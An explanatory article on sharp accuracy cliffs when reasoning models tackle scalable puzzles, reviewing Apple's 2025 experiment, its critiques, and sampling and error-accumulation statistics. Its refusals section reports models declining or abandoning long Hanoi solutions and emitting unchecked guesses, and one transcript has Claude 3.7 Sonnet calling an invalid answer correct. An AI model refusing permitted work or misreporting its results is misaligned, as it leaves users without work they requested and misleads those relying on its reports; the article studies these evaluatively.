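# What sharp performance cliffs on scalable puzzles tell evaluators about capability limits

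## What a scalable puzzle measures, and the 2025 experiment that found a collapse

A scalable task family is a set of tasks that share the same rules and differ in size. A well-known example is Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. Each added disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. The number that sets a task's difficulty, here the number of disks, is called the difficulty parameter. A single puzzle from the family, such as the one with three disks, is called an instance.

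AI researchers use such families to test language models, especially reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. Developers call this text "thinking", and its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) serves as a measure of effort. A tester gives the model multiple attempts at each size and plots the share that succeed against the difficulty parameter. The resulting accuracy curve often stays high for small sizes and then drops to almost zero over a small range. Such a drop is called a performance cliff.

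Performance cliffs became a public controversy in June 2025, when a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2025). The team ran several reasoning models on four scalable puzzles, and every model went from success to near-total failure as the puzzles grew. Some readers saw this as proof that the models do not reason, while others blamed the test or the length of the answers.

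### The collapse point and the width of the fall

Two numbers describe a cliff. The collapse point is the difficulty at which accuracy crosses 50%. The width is how far the difficulty parameter has to rise for accuracy to go from high to low, for instance from 90% to 10%. A logistic curve is a convenient model of the fall:

A(λ) = 1 / (1 + e^((λ − λ₀)/s))

Here A is accuracy, λ is the difficulty parameter, λ₀ is the collapse point and s sets the steepness. Accuracy falls from 90% to 10% as λ increases by 2 ln 9 × s, or about 4.4s, so a cliff is a curve with a small s.

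Papers differ on where to place the collapse. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, place it at the value of λ where accuracy changes fastest. For a logistic curve, this is also the 50% point, because the curve is steepest at its midpoint. The two points can differ when the curve is asymmetric. Suppose a model drops from 95% to 55% between levels 3 and 4, then sinks slowly through 45% and 30%. Its steepest fall is between levels 3 and 4, but it crosses 50% between levels 4 and 5. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which uses mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing programs, instead gives the difficulties at which each model succeeds 80% and 50% of the time. The gap between them is another way to express width.

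The apparent width of a cliff also depends on what the tester counts. Going from seven disks to eight adds only one disk, but it raises the shortest Hanoi solution from 127 moves to 255. If a model starts failing when one disk is added, it does so as the number of moves roughly doubles, so the same results plotted against moves show a much gentler slope. Because the puzzle can only grow by whole disks, testers can't locate a Hanoi collapse more precisely than between two neighbouring sizes.

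The curve measures the chance of a completely correct answer under one combination of prompt, tools, token budget, number of attempts and grader. To pass a single instance, a model has to interpret the rules correctly, find a plan, keep track of the position as it changes and write out every move in the required format. A failure does not show which of these steps went wrong.

### The four puzzles

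Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because they distrusted the usual mathematics and coding tests. Questions from those tests may already be in a model's training data, and evaluators can't make them harder by a known amount. With a puzzle, evaluators can set the difficulty by changing a parameter, and a small program can check every move of a proposed solution.

In Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes sit on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the player must move the whole stack to the third peg. The player moves one disk at a time, always from the top of a stack, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move the other N − 1 disks to the spare peg, then move the largest, then move the N − 1 disks back on top. If M(N) is the fewest moves needed for N disks, then M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, which gives M(N)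 = 2^N − 1. Three disks take 7 moves, five take 31 and ten take 1,023.

Checker Jumping is a puzzle on a single row of squares. N red checkers start on the left and N blue ones on the right, with one empty square between them, and the two colours have to change places. A checker may slide forward into the empty square or jump forward into it over one checker of the other colour, but it may never move backward. The shortest solution has (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves. Each of the 2N checkers must advance N + 1 squares, for a total of 2N(N + 1) squares. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N^2 jumps of two squares each. Single slides cover the remaining 2N squares, so the total is N^2 + 2N = (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves. The shortest solution has 15 moves with three checkers a side and 24 with four.

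River Crossing involves N actors and their N agents, who must cross a river in one boat. The boat holds two people if there are three pairs or fewer and three people otherwise, and it cannot cross empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, in the boat or on either bank, unless the actor's own agent is also there. Two pairs can cross in five trips, while three pairs need eleven.

In Blocks World, the player restacks N lettered blocks by moving one top block at a time. The blocks start in two stacks, with a third place left empty as working space. In the Apple version, the goal is always a single stack that alternates blocks from the two original stacks, so the player must take both apart completely. The shortest solution grows roughly in proportion to N for both River Crossing and Blocks World.

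### How Apple ran the test

The experiment mainly compared two pairs of models. One was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and the other was DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 and its standard counterpart, V3. Shojaee and colleagues chose these because both companies let outsiders read the thinking text. They added versions of OpenAI's o3-mini for tests where only the final score mattered. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and none of the models could run code. The prompt gave the rules, a small worked example and a format for the list of moves.

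The team collected 25 samples for each model at each puzzle size. A simulator ran the proposed moves one by one. The solution did not have to be the shortest, but an attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move. The team also excluded responses that ignored the requested format, so formatting errors did not count as failures.

Twenty-five samples per puzzle size locate a cliff fairly well but give a poor estimate of the success rate beyond it. If a model's true success rate is 50%, the observed rate will usually fall between 30% and 70%. A model that succeeds one time in ten will still fail all 25 attempts about 7% of the time. The samples at a given size are also repeats of one puzzle, since N fixes the starting position and the goal in all four families. They measure how much the model varies from attempt to attempt, but can't show whether some eight-disk or four-pair puzzles are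 harder than others.

### What the team found

Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes of difficulty. On the easiest instances, standard models did better than reasoning models, which tended to find the right answer early and then go on to explore wrong ones. In the middle range, the reasoning models solved sizes that the standard models could not. On the hardest instances, both kinds scored about zero. The reasoning models collapsed at larger sizes than the standard models did, by a margin that depended on the model and the puzzle.

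| Puzzle | What N counts | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | disks | 2^N − 1 moves | from 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | checkers of each colour | (N + 1)^2 − 1 moves | around 4 a side (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | actor–agent pairs | roughly linear in N | mostly from 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | blocks | roughly linear in N | DeepSeek-R1: 44% at 4 blocks, collapse at 30 |

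The Hanoi cliff is narrow when measured in disks. DeepSeek-R1 still solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and had collapsed at nine. Its performance on Blocks World declined more gradually. By the 50% definition, the model was already past its collapse point at four blocks, yet the Apple team puts its full collapse at 30 blocks, so "collapse" can mean a long slope as well as a sudden drop. Other researchers have confirmed where the Hanoi cliff lies. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran only Tower of Hanoi, which is solvable at every size, and put the limit at roughly seven to eight disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1.

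The paper became famous for two further observations: near the collapse point, the models began to write fewer thinking tokens even though they had plenty of token budget left, and including a solution algorithm in the prompt did not help them solve harder puzzles.

Within one puzzle, accuracy fell as answers got longer, but answer length predicted very little about accuracy across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was almost perfect on Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. More generally, the reasoning models got more than half their attempts right on Hanoi instances of around a hundred moves and consistently failed other puzzles whose answers were about a tenth as long.

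Shojaee and colleagues reject the explanation that River Crossing offers more choices at each move, because at the sizes in question there are far fewer possible 11-move crossings than possible 255-move Hanoi solutions. They suspect instead that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models saw few of them in training. That is a guess, since the team had no access to the training data, but it led them to a sensible warning that a model's difficulties need not follow a puzzle's mathematical complexity. They therefore use N mainly to track a model within one puzzle, not to compare puzzles. So "three pairs" and "eight disks" are not measurements on a common scale of reasoning ability, because the point of collapse depends on the model, the puzzle and the set-up together.

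### What has changed since

Newer models have since replaced those in the Apple experiment. In a test published in April 2026, Utsho and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet again, along with five other models, on nine puzzles with five or six levels of difficulty each. On the puzzles with many interlocking constraints or long plans, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke down between levels 1 and 3. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro reached level 5 or 6 on most of the nine puzzles. It was correct in about 80% of all its attempts, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in more than 70%.

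The ranking still depended on the puzzle. GPT-5 Pro solved logical satisfiability problems through level 6, while most of the others failed from level 3 on, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through level 4 of Tower of Hanoi. At every level of Sudoku, nearly all the models failed.

Newer models have since overtaken those. On Project Euler, the best model's 50% point rose from 0.09-hour problems in March 2025 to 4.28-hour problems in March 2026, a 47-fold increase in less than a year, according to *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*. The individual estimates are imprecise (the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 1.77 to 9.25 hours), but the upward trend is clear. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of visual puzzles that require inferring an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In mathematics,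 an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question, in May 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* describes a later success, achieved in under an hour by a system of 64 agents, some assigned to attack the others' proofs.

Accuracy still falls as tasks grow. *Openhagen Worlds* (November 2026) is a set of simulated research tasks for AI agents, with families that scale in more than one way. A strong current model solved most of the single questions and short campaigns but only 8 of 14 campaigns with eight stages, while the benchmark's reference solver, or oracle, solved 13. Length lowered the model's accuracy much more than extra hidden structure within a single question, such as an instrument that drifts or a few false laboratory results. With that added structure, the model still solved seven or eight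 out of eight instances. *LEAD* (2026) still uses Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, to separate errors in choosing a move from errors in working out the resulting position.

Researchers still disagree about whether any of this is reasoning, but the dispute is now mainly about how the models get their results. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in Quanta Magazine in July 2026, found nobody who denied that the models produce significant and accurate results. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that training models to write out intermediate steps makes them more accurate. She adds that the steps do not always reflect what happens inside the model and that many can be deleted without harm. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks the models retrieve and combine patterns from training more than they follow an algorithm. On this view, the Apple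 team found an "inference horizon", the number of steps that training has taught a model to follow, and newer models have extended it unevenly.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the Apple results "wrong" and attributed them to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. He told Quanta Magazine that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. Bubeck is well placed to know, but he also has an interest in the answer. He cited no rerun of the four puzzles and said only that it would be interesting to revisit them. His account of the performance curve is close to the one in which training sets a model's horizon, because both imply a cliff that moves when the training changes. Tal Linzen of New York University, whose group published results like Apple's, wants a system that applies an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not".

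### Four explanations for one curve

Better scores in 2026 do not show why the 2025 models failed, and the same question arises each time performance collapses at a larger puzzle size.

The Apple team concluded that reasoning models fail to develop reasoning that carries over beyond a certain complexity. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, went further in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He noted that Herbert Simon had solved Tower of Hanoi with an AI program in 1957 and that beginning students solve it routinely, and he argued that a system that cannot do the same is very unlikely to lead to human-level general intelligence. Marcus conceded that plenty of people also go wrong at eight disks, but replied that people built computers to get past such weaknesses. That is a good argument against using a language model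 on its own as a calculator, but it is weaker as evidence about reasoning, because people who slip at eight disks have usually understood the puzzle.

The test itself may also be at fault. A grader may mark a model down for failing an unsolvable instance or for giving an answer that exceeds the token budget, and critics raised both complaints against the first version of the Apple paper. In the revision, the team cut Hanoi to at most 12 disks and River Crossing to fewer than six pairs, and pointed out that most of the failures begin at smaller sizes. A model may also stop short of writing out a thousand moves that it could in principle produce. *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, a 2025 round-up of objections, quotes a user who saw that above about seven disks, Claude Sonnet stopped working through the individual steps and instead stated the algorithm and then gave its answer.

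The same user suggested a third explanation, the accumulation of small errors. If a model carries out each step correctly with probability p (its step accuracy), and errors are independent and can't be corrected, it completes L steps with probability p^L. At 99% step accuracy, a model would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% of the time and eight disks 8% of the time. This produces a cliff even though the model's step accuracy stays the same. But at 99%, a model would also get three pairs across the river in about 90% of attempts, and the models failed with three pairs. No single step accuracy fits both puzzles. Either a step in River Crossing is much harder than a step in Hanoi, or something other than accumulated errors explains the failures in one of them.

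Under the p^L formula, a system that follows the right algorithm but makes an error once in a hundred steps will also collapse sharply. A sharp collapse alone therefore cannot distinguish algorithmic reasoning from pattern matching, although it is often taken as a sign of pattern matching. Utsho and colleagues start from the hypothesis that genuine algorithmic reasoning should degrade gradually, so an abrupt collapse points to pattern matching, yet they also give this formula and note that it leads to sharp collapse.

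Finally, some instances are hard for every solver. The standard example is random 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of randomly drawn constraints, each on three variables. Its difficulty depends on the constraint density, which is the number of constraints divided by the number of variables, and peaks near a density of 4.26. A model that fails near this peak is failing on instances where purpose-built software also needs the most computation. Tower of Hanoi has no such peak. The rule for choosing the next move is as simple with twelve disks as with three, and the difficulty comes from the number of moves.

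These explanations can all apply to one curve. For example, a model might have a step accuracy of 99.5% on Hanoi and a token budget that runs out after 500 moves. Step errors alone would reduce its score to 53% at seven disks and 28% at eight. It would score zero at nine disks because the solution takes 511 moves, which exceeds the budget. The collapse point between seven and eight disks would therefore reflect the model's errors, while the zero at nine would be caused by the test's token limit. A larger budget would raise the nine-disk score to about 8% without moving the collapse point.

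A reference solver similarly helps to identify why a model fails. On the eight-stage campaigns in *Openhagen Worlds*, the oracle solver lost one of 14 and the model lost six, so task difficulty can account for about one of the model's failures. The other five must come from the model or the set-up around it.

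## Checking that the instances can be solved and the answers given

A reference solver can also expose a faulty test before anyone runs a model. Before attributing a cliff to the model, testers should check that every instance has a solution, that a correct answer fits in the token budget, that the grader accepts what the prompt asks for, that refusals and badly formatted answers are not counted as reasoning errors, and that there are enough attempts. This order makes sense because the first two checks need only a short program and some arithmetic, while the last can take thousands of runs.

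The argument over the Apple experiment touched on all five. Much of it goes back to a short comment from June. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse came mainly from the design of the experiment. Anthropic's model Claude Opus wrote most of the text, and Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors, not a genuine rebuttal, as The Decoder reported. The comment still went viral, and some of its claims are correct. Most of them are easy to check without trusting either author.

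### River crossings that nobody can complete

In the first version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues tested River Crossing with six or more pairs and a three-seat boat, and scored every attempt at these instances as a failure. That many pairs cannot cross with only three seats, so no answer could have passed.

To prove this, suppose there are agents on both banks. Every actor must then be on the same bank as their own agent, because an actor on the opposite bank would be with somebody else's agent and without their own. So the people on each bank form whole pairs. From such a position, a boat trip can either carry whole pairs or take every agent off one bank. A three-seat boat holds only one whole pair, and ferrying one pair at a time makes no progress, because a pair has to bring the boat back.

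At the start, a group can at most send three actors ahead and then three agents to join them, which puts three pairs on the far bank. One pair returns with the boat, leaving two pairs across and N − 2 pairs on the near side. To make further progress, all N − 2 agents on the near side must cross together. With five pairs, the three remaining agents just fit in the boat, but with six pairs there are four and the boat is too small.

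For a boat with k seats, where k is two or three, the same argument gives a limit of 2k − 1 pairs. Two seats are enough for three pairs, and three seats for five. A fourth seat removes the limit because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, so each round trip leaves one more pair on the far bank.

Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, listed the positions a group can reach from the start and proved that five pairs can cross with a three-seat boat but six cannot. Six pairs can reach only 17 positions, if positions that differ only in who is who count as one, and none of these has everyone across. The limit was known long before that. Luca Pacioli noted in the early sixteenth century that four or five couples need a three-seat boat. John McCarthy included the three-seat boat in a 1998 list of variations on the missionaries-and-cannibals puzzle, which has the same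 solutions when individuals aren't distinguished. *LLM+AL* (2025), which uses McCarthy's list to test a planning system, gives the same limit.

Testers who don't know this history can still use a breadth-first search to check whether a puzzle is solvable. The search tries every legal move from the opening position, then every legal move from each new position it reaches, until it finds the goal or runs out of new positions. On puzzles this small it finishes almost at once, and it also gives the length of the shortest solution. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) uses such a search to verify the solution lengths of all four Apple puzzles, and notes that the length for River Crossing depends on the number of seats as well as the number of pairs.

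With the boats used for the Apple curve, the shortest crossings for two, three, four and five pairs take 5, 11, 9 and 11 trips. The solution gets shorter at four pairs because the boat gains a seat. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for this series, even where every instance is solvable.

Removing the impossible instances does not remove the cliff because, as Shojaee and colleagues replied, the models were already failing at three pairs, which is solvable. Mistakenly including them added meaningless zeros beyond the collapse point but did not move that point. Lawsen also claimed that models scored zero for correctly recognising that a puzzle had no solution, but gave no example of a model recognising this. Testers can measure that skill by deliberately including impossible instances, as long as the prompt allows "no solution" as an answer and the grader gives credit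 for it.

### Whether a full answer fits

For Tower of Hanoi, every size has a solution, but the longer ones may not fit in the token budget. Lawsen estimated that one move in the required format takes about 10 tokens. A complete move list for N disks then needs about

T(N) ≈ 10(2^N − 1) + C

tokens, where C is a small allowance for the surrounding text. Leaving out C, the arithmetic for Apple's limit of 64,000 tokens is:

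| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one full list | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

Lawsen put the largest possible size at 12 to 13 disks, which means 12 because disks come in whole numbers. The maximum drops to 11 if the model drafts the full list of moves in its thinking before copying it into the answer, because two 12-disk lists exceed the token limit.

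An earlier version of the comment had put the limit at six or seven disks, where the models began to fail. It assumed that a model writes out the whole list again after every move. The first move adds one entry, the second adds two, and so on, so a solution with M moves has M(M + 1)/2 entries. At 10 tokens an entry, that is about 20,000 tokens for six disks and 81,000 for seven. Readers pointed out that the models skip to the final list. Lawsen accepted this and also admitted that the text had given 5 tokens per move while the formulas used 10.

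The correction removed the strongest part of the argument. The budget has room for solutions of up to 12 disks, so it cannot explain a collapse at seven or eight, as Shojaee and colleagues pointed out in their reply. Lawsen's remaining argument was that models cut their answers short because they behave as if space were running out, even when it is not. This claim is more about refusals than about space, so it needs different evidence.

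Counting the answers that stopped because they hit the token limit is a more direct check than these estimates. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* predicted that token use would grow quickly, much as Lawsen's first version did, but found no cut-off answers under a 64,000-token budget.

Lawsen also tried to test the models without requiring a long answer. The prompt asked for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 all did this with "very high accuracy", in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives neither a score nor a number of trials, and acknowledges in a footnote that the budget was too small for a proper sample. Still, the result is plausible, because the recursive solution to Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. It is good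 evidence that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry out 32,767 moves, because the computer that runs the function does that.

### Whether the grader and the prompt agree

A model can also lose marks or waste effort because the grader checks a different task from the one in the prompt. The first version of Apple's Blocks World prompt asked for the minimum sequence of moves, while the simulator accepted any legal sequence that reached the goal. Lawsen pointed out that these are very different problems. A simple method finds a near-shortest solution in time proportional to the number of blocks, but finding the shortest is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every large instance. A model that followed the prompt literally might spend its tokens looking for a shorter solution after finding one that would pass.

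Lawsen did not test whether this happened, so the size of the effect is unknown. Shojaee and colleagues removed "minimum" from the Blocks World prompt in their revision. The Checker Jumping prompt also asked for the minimum, but the word makes no difference there because every complete solution has the same length under the rules.

The simulator was the right choice of grader because puzzles often have many correct answers, and a grader that compares answers with one stored solution will reject most of them. Efimova counts 486 different shortest solutions for three pairs in a two-seat boat.

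Worked examples in a prompt can distort scores on the smallest puzzles. Apple's prompt for River Crossing included a complete, valid solution for two pairs, and its prompt for Tower of Hanoi included one for three disks, so a model could pass at those sizes by copying. This doesn't affect where the cliff lies, but a tester fitting a curve to the results should leave those two points out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still got two pairs wrong in a transcript that Shojaee and colleagues printed as an example of failure. Its answer left an actor with a rival agent on the third trip, yet the model labeled it correct.

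Another of their transcripts shows why it is useful to read the prompt exactly as the model received it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved Tower of Hanoi with two disks straight away but went over the same solution six more times, which the team marked as needless repetition. At least part of that repetition was a reaction to a typing error in the prompt, which garbled the goal so that it seemed to list only disk 1 on the third peg. The model twice flagged the wording, went through what it might mean and settled on the standard goal. Its final answer was correct.

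### Refusals and unreadable answers

Models sometimes decline to write out long solutions. Lawsen's comment quotes a model that broke off a Hanoi solution "to avoid making this too long". In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, described rerunning Tower of Hanoi and reading the outputs. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong move list without working through it. In Anthropic's chat app, Claude Opus 4 regularly refused to try.

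This is a simple explanation for Apple's finding that the models wrote fewer thinking tokens as the puzzles got harder, since a model that stops working through the moves will write less. It explains the collapse in accuracy less well, because Chan saw the behaviour starting at nine disks, when accuracy had already fallen. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 50 of 255, so the models were writing out long lists that contained errors. Some of those lists may have been guesses like those Chan saw, but finding out how many would require reading the transcripts.

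Apple's filter removes badly formatted answers, so it would not have caught a model that gives up and then prints a neatly formatted guess. That guess counts as a reasoning failure. An outright refusal has no move list, so the filter removes it from the sample. Giving up can therefore lower the score or leave it unchanged, depending on what the model prints at the end.

The treatment of refusals can change the measured accuracy a lot. Suppose that out of 25 attempts, ten are refusals, three are correct and twelve contain a wrong move. Accuracy is 12% if refusals count as failures and 20% if the tester leaves them out. Both rates are valid, but the first measures how often the model delivers a solution, and the second measures how often it succeeds when it tries. The safest practice is to publish the counts for correct answers, wrong moves, refusals, unreadable answers and answers that hit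 the token limit, so that readers can work out either rate.

### A rerun with a different model

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council tested several of these repairs. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, they reran Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using ten attempts per setting.

For Tower of Hanoi, Gemini had to give only the next few moves at a time, and each new request started from the position it had reached. No single answer was long, so neither the token limit nor a reluctance to write long lists should have mattered much. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. This is the best evidence that output length alone did not cause the Hanoi cliff.

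The Gemini results do not show how much shorter answers help, because the team did not compare them with Gemini solving the whole puzzle in one go. It compared them with Apple's curves for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which it had estimated by eye from the published plots. A model asked for a few moves at a time also still has to get all 255 right, so small errors can add up across requests as they do within one long answer.

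In another variant, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. This did worse and began to fail at four disks, a puzzle that takes only 15 moves to solve. In most of these attempts, the copies made only legal moves but shifted disks back and forth without reaching the goal, using many tokens. A pass-or-fail score gives this the same zero as an illegal move, though the two failures are quite different.

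The River Crossing results were very different when the team used only solvable settings. Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-seat boat. It also had little trouble with a two-seat boat, for which puzzles are solvable up to three pairs. The hardest settings were four and five pairs with a three-seat boat, where the model used the most tokens and had its lowest success rates.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds, because the 197-trip solution is almost entirely repetition. With four seats, the group can make the same round trip 98 times, with two pairs going over and one coming back, and then send the last two pairs across. Five pairs with three seats need just 11 trips, as do three pairs with two seats, so solution length can't explain why Gemini struggled with one and not the other. The limited number of seats can't explain it alone either, because both puzzles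 have the largest number of pairs that their boat can get across, and in both, agents have to fill every seat on two of the trips. One possible reason is that three pairs with two seats is the classic puzzle, which Efimova traces back to about the year 800, so Gemini may have seen its solution many times in training.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues blame a shortage of valid solutions for the difficulty at five pairs. They mistakenly describe puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-seat boat as longer but more forgiving. By their own solvability rule, those puzzles have no solution, and difficulty eases beyond five pairs only when the boat has a fourth seat.

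The easy two-seat puzzles matter most for the Apple experiment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed at three pairs, but a different model solved puzzles of that kind easily in the same year, with nearly the same prompts. The failure at three pairs therefore depended on the model and was not inevitable for reasoning models in general.

### How many failures make a zero

The last check is whether there are enough attempts. If a model's true success rate is p and its attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

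p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 attempts, this is close to 3/n.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With 25 attempts per size, a score of zero on Apple's curves is compatible with a model that succeeds about one time in nine. With the ten attempts of the Spanish rerun, it is compatible with one time in four. Small samples also limit claims of success, since ten successes out of ten only show that the true rate is probably above 74%. Samples of this size are large enough to show that accuracy fell steeply, but not that a model cannot do something. Showing that would take many more attempts, and at up to 64,000 tokens each, 3,000 attempts could use as many as 192 million tokens for one puzzle size.

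Reporting percentages without counts also makes the scores harder to interpret. With 25 samples, every score should be a multiple of 4%, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 18.2% with eight disks and 44.1% with four blocks. The 18.2% could be 4 successes out of 22, if the format filter had removed three answers, or 2 out of 11. The 95% range for the true rate is about 5% to 40% for 4 out of 22 and 2% to 52% for 2 out of 11. No sample of 25 or fewer gives 44.1%. The smallest that does is 15 out of 34, so the team must have used a different number of attempts for the four-block puzzle.

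Repeated attempts only add information if they can differ. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At temperature zero, the model takes the most likely token every time, so apart from the effects of small numerical differences, it gives the same answer to the same prompt. Since Apple's Tower of Hanoi has only one instance per size, repeating the test at temperature zero produces little more than a single pass or fail for each number of disks.

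Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero to test whether random sampling was causing the collapse. It failed at eight disks and at four blocks. They concluded that randomness was not the main cause, and that it even delayed the collapse slightly, since the model had some successes at both sizes with normal sampling. The first conclusion is reasonable, because the model failed at similar sizes without any randomness. The second is much weaker, because a model that solves four blocks 44.1% of the time would fail a single attempt more often than not, so one failure at temperature zero is little evidence that random sampling helps.

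A better way to get more data is to make more instances. N disks have 3^N legal positions, because each disk can be on any of the three pegs and the order on each peg is fixed. Eight disks therefore have 6,561 positions, from which a tester can draw a random start and a random goal. Some of these puzzles will have much shorter solutions than the standard one, so the tester should use breadth-first search to group them by the length of the shortest solution. Testing a model on them would also show whether it fails on long Hanoi solutions in general or only on the standard one, which starts with every disk on the first peg.

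## Working out how much of a cliff small errors explain

Once testers have ruled out impossible puzzles, cut-off answers and grading faults, they can test whether accumulated small errors explain the cliff. This explanation gives numerical predictions, so testers can calculate how much of the fall it accounts for and how much needs another cause.

### From step accuracy to an accuracy curve

Because the probabilities of independent steps multiply, a model with step accuracy p completes L steps with probability p^L. This assumes that p is the same at every step and that the model never repairs a mistake. On Tower of Hanoi, a model that slips once in a thousand moves (p = 0.999) would score as follows:

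| Disks | Moves | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

One more disk raises the number of moves from L to 2L + 1, so a success rate of A becomes p × A^2. Since p is close to 1, each added disk roughly squares the success rate. Squaring hardly changes a number near 1 but makes a small number much smaller, so the curve starts flat and then drops.

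Setting p^L equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the model completes at that rate:

H = ln s / ln p

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call this the horizon length and normally set s at 50%. A step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of 69 steps, 99.9% gives 693 and 99.99% gives 6,931. Three models with these accuracies would score almost the same on a test of single steps, yet each could complete tasks ten times as long as the one before. On Tower of Hanoi, a tenfold longer horizon adds only about 3.3 disks, because each disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

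The formula also determines the width of the cliff. For accuracy to fall from 90% to 10%, the task must become about 22 times as long (ln 0.1 / ln 0.9), whatever the value of p. On Tower of Hanoi, that takes about four and a half more disks. If a Hanoi curve drops from 90% to 10% within one or two disks, a constant error rate cannot fully explain the drop.

### DeepSeek-R1 at eight and nine disks

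In the Apple experiment, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks and collapsed at nine. If its error rate was constant, its accuracy per move was 0.182^(1/255), or about 99.3%, which is one error in 150 moves. The formula then predicts a 3.3% success rate at nine disks. At that rate, a model would fail all 25 attempts about 43% of the time, so small errors are enough to explain the fall from eight disks to nine.

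This is a weak test, however, because the 18.2% is uncertain. Over its plausible range of 5% to 40%, the prediction for nine disks runs from 0.3% to 16%, so almost any low score would have fitted.

Smaller puzzles provide a better test. If R1 made one error per 150 moves, it should solve seven disks 43% of the time, six disks 66% and five disks 81%, so it should fail about five of 25 attempts at five disks. If it hardly ever fails at that size, its error rate must rise as the puzzle grows.

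### Where the first error falls

The position of the first wrong move is another check. If each move has the same chance p of being correct, the chance that the first error comes at move k is p^(k − 1) × (1 − p). This doesn't depend on the number of disks, so adding disks allows a longer list of moves but should not make the early ones less reliable.

Shojaee and colleagues found otherwise for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. Its first error came around move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with twelve. The moves themselves cannot explain the difference, because the shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the complete solution for ten.

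Chance could produce some of this gap, since the position of the first error varies widely even when the error rate is constant. If the two positions are averages over 25 attempts each, chance would produce a twofold difference less than 2% of the time. A difference that large would not be surprising if they come from only a few transcripts.

The same model's results at five disks are harder to explain with a constant error rate. With one error per 100 moves, it would solve a 31-move puzzle 73% of the time, and with one per 50 moves, only 53%, but its score was almost perfect. So its early moves were less reliable on large puzzles than on small ones. This may be partly because it was giving up, which Lawrence Chan saw from nine disks upward.

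Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025), in *seqBench*, found a similar pattern in mazes with locked doors and keys. They fitted success rates with the curve e^(−L/L₀), which is p^L in another form. L₀, the path length at which success falls to 37%, ranged from 1.6 actions for Llama-3.2-3B to 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The success rates lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as they would if the error rate were fixed. But the models were much more likely to go wrong at an early step, such as the fifth, when the path had 80 steps than when it had 20. A fixed error rate cannot produce that difference, so a good exponential fit does not prove that the rate is fixed.

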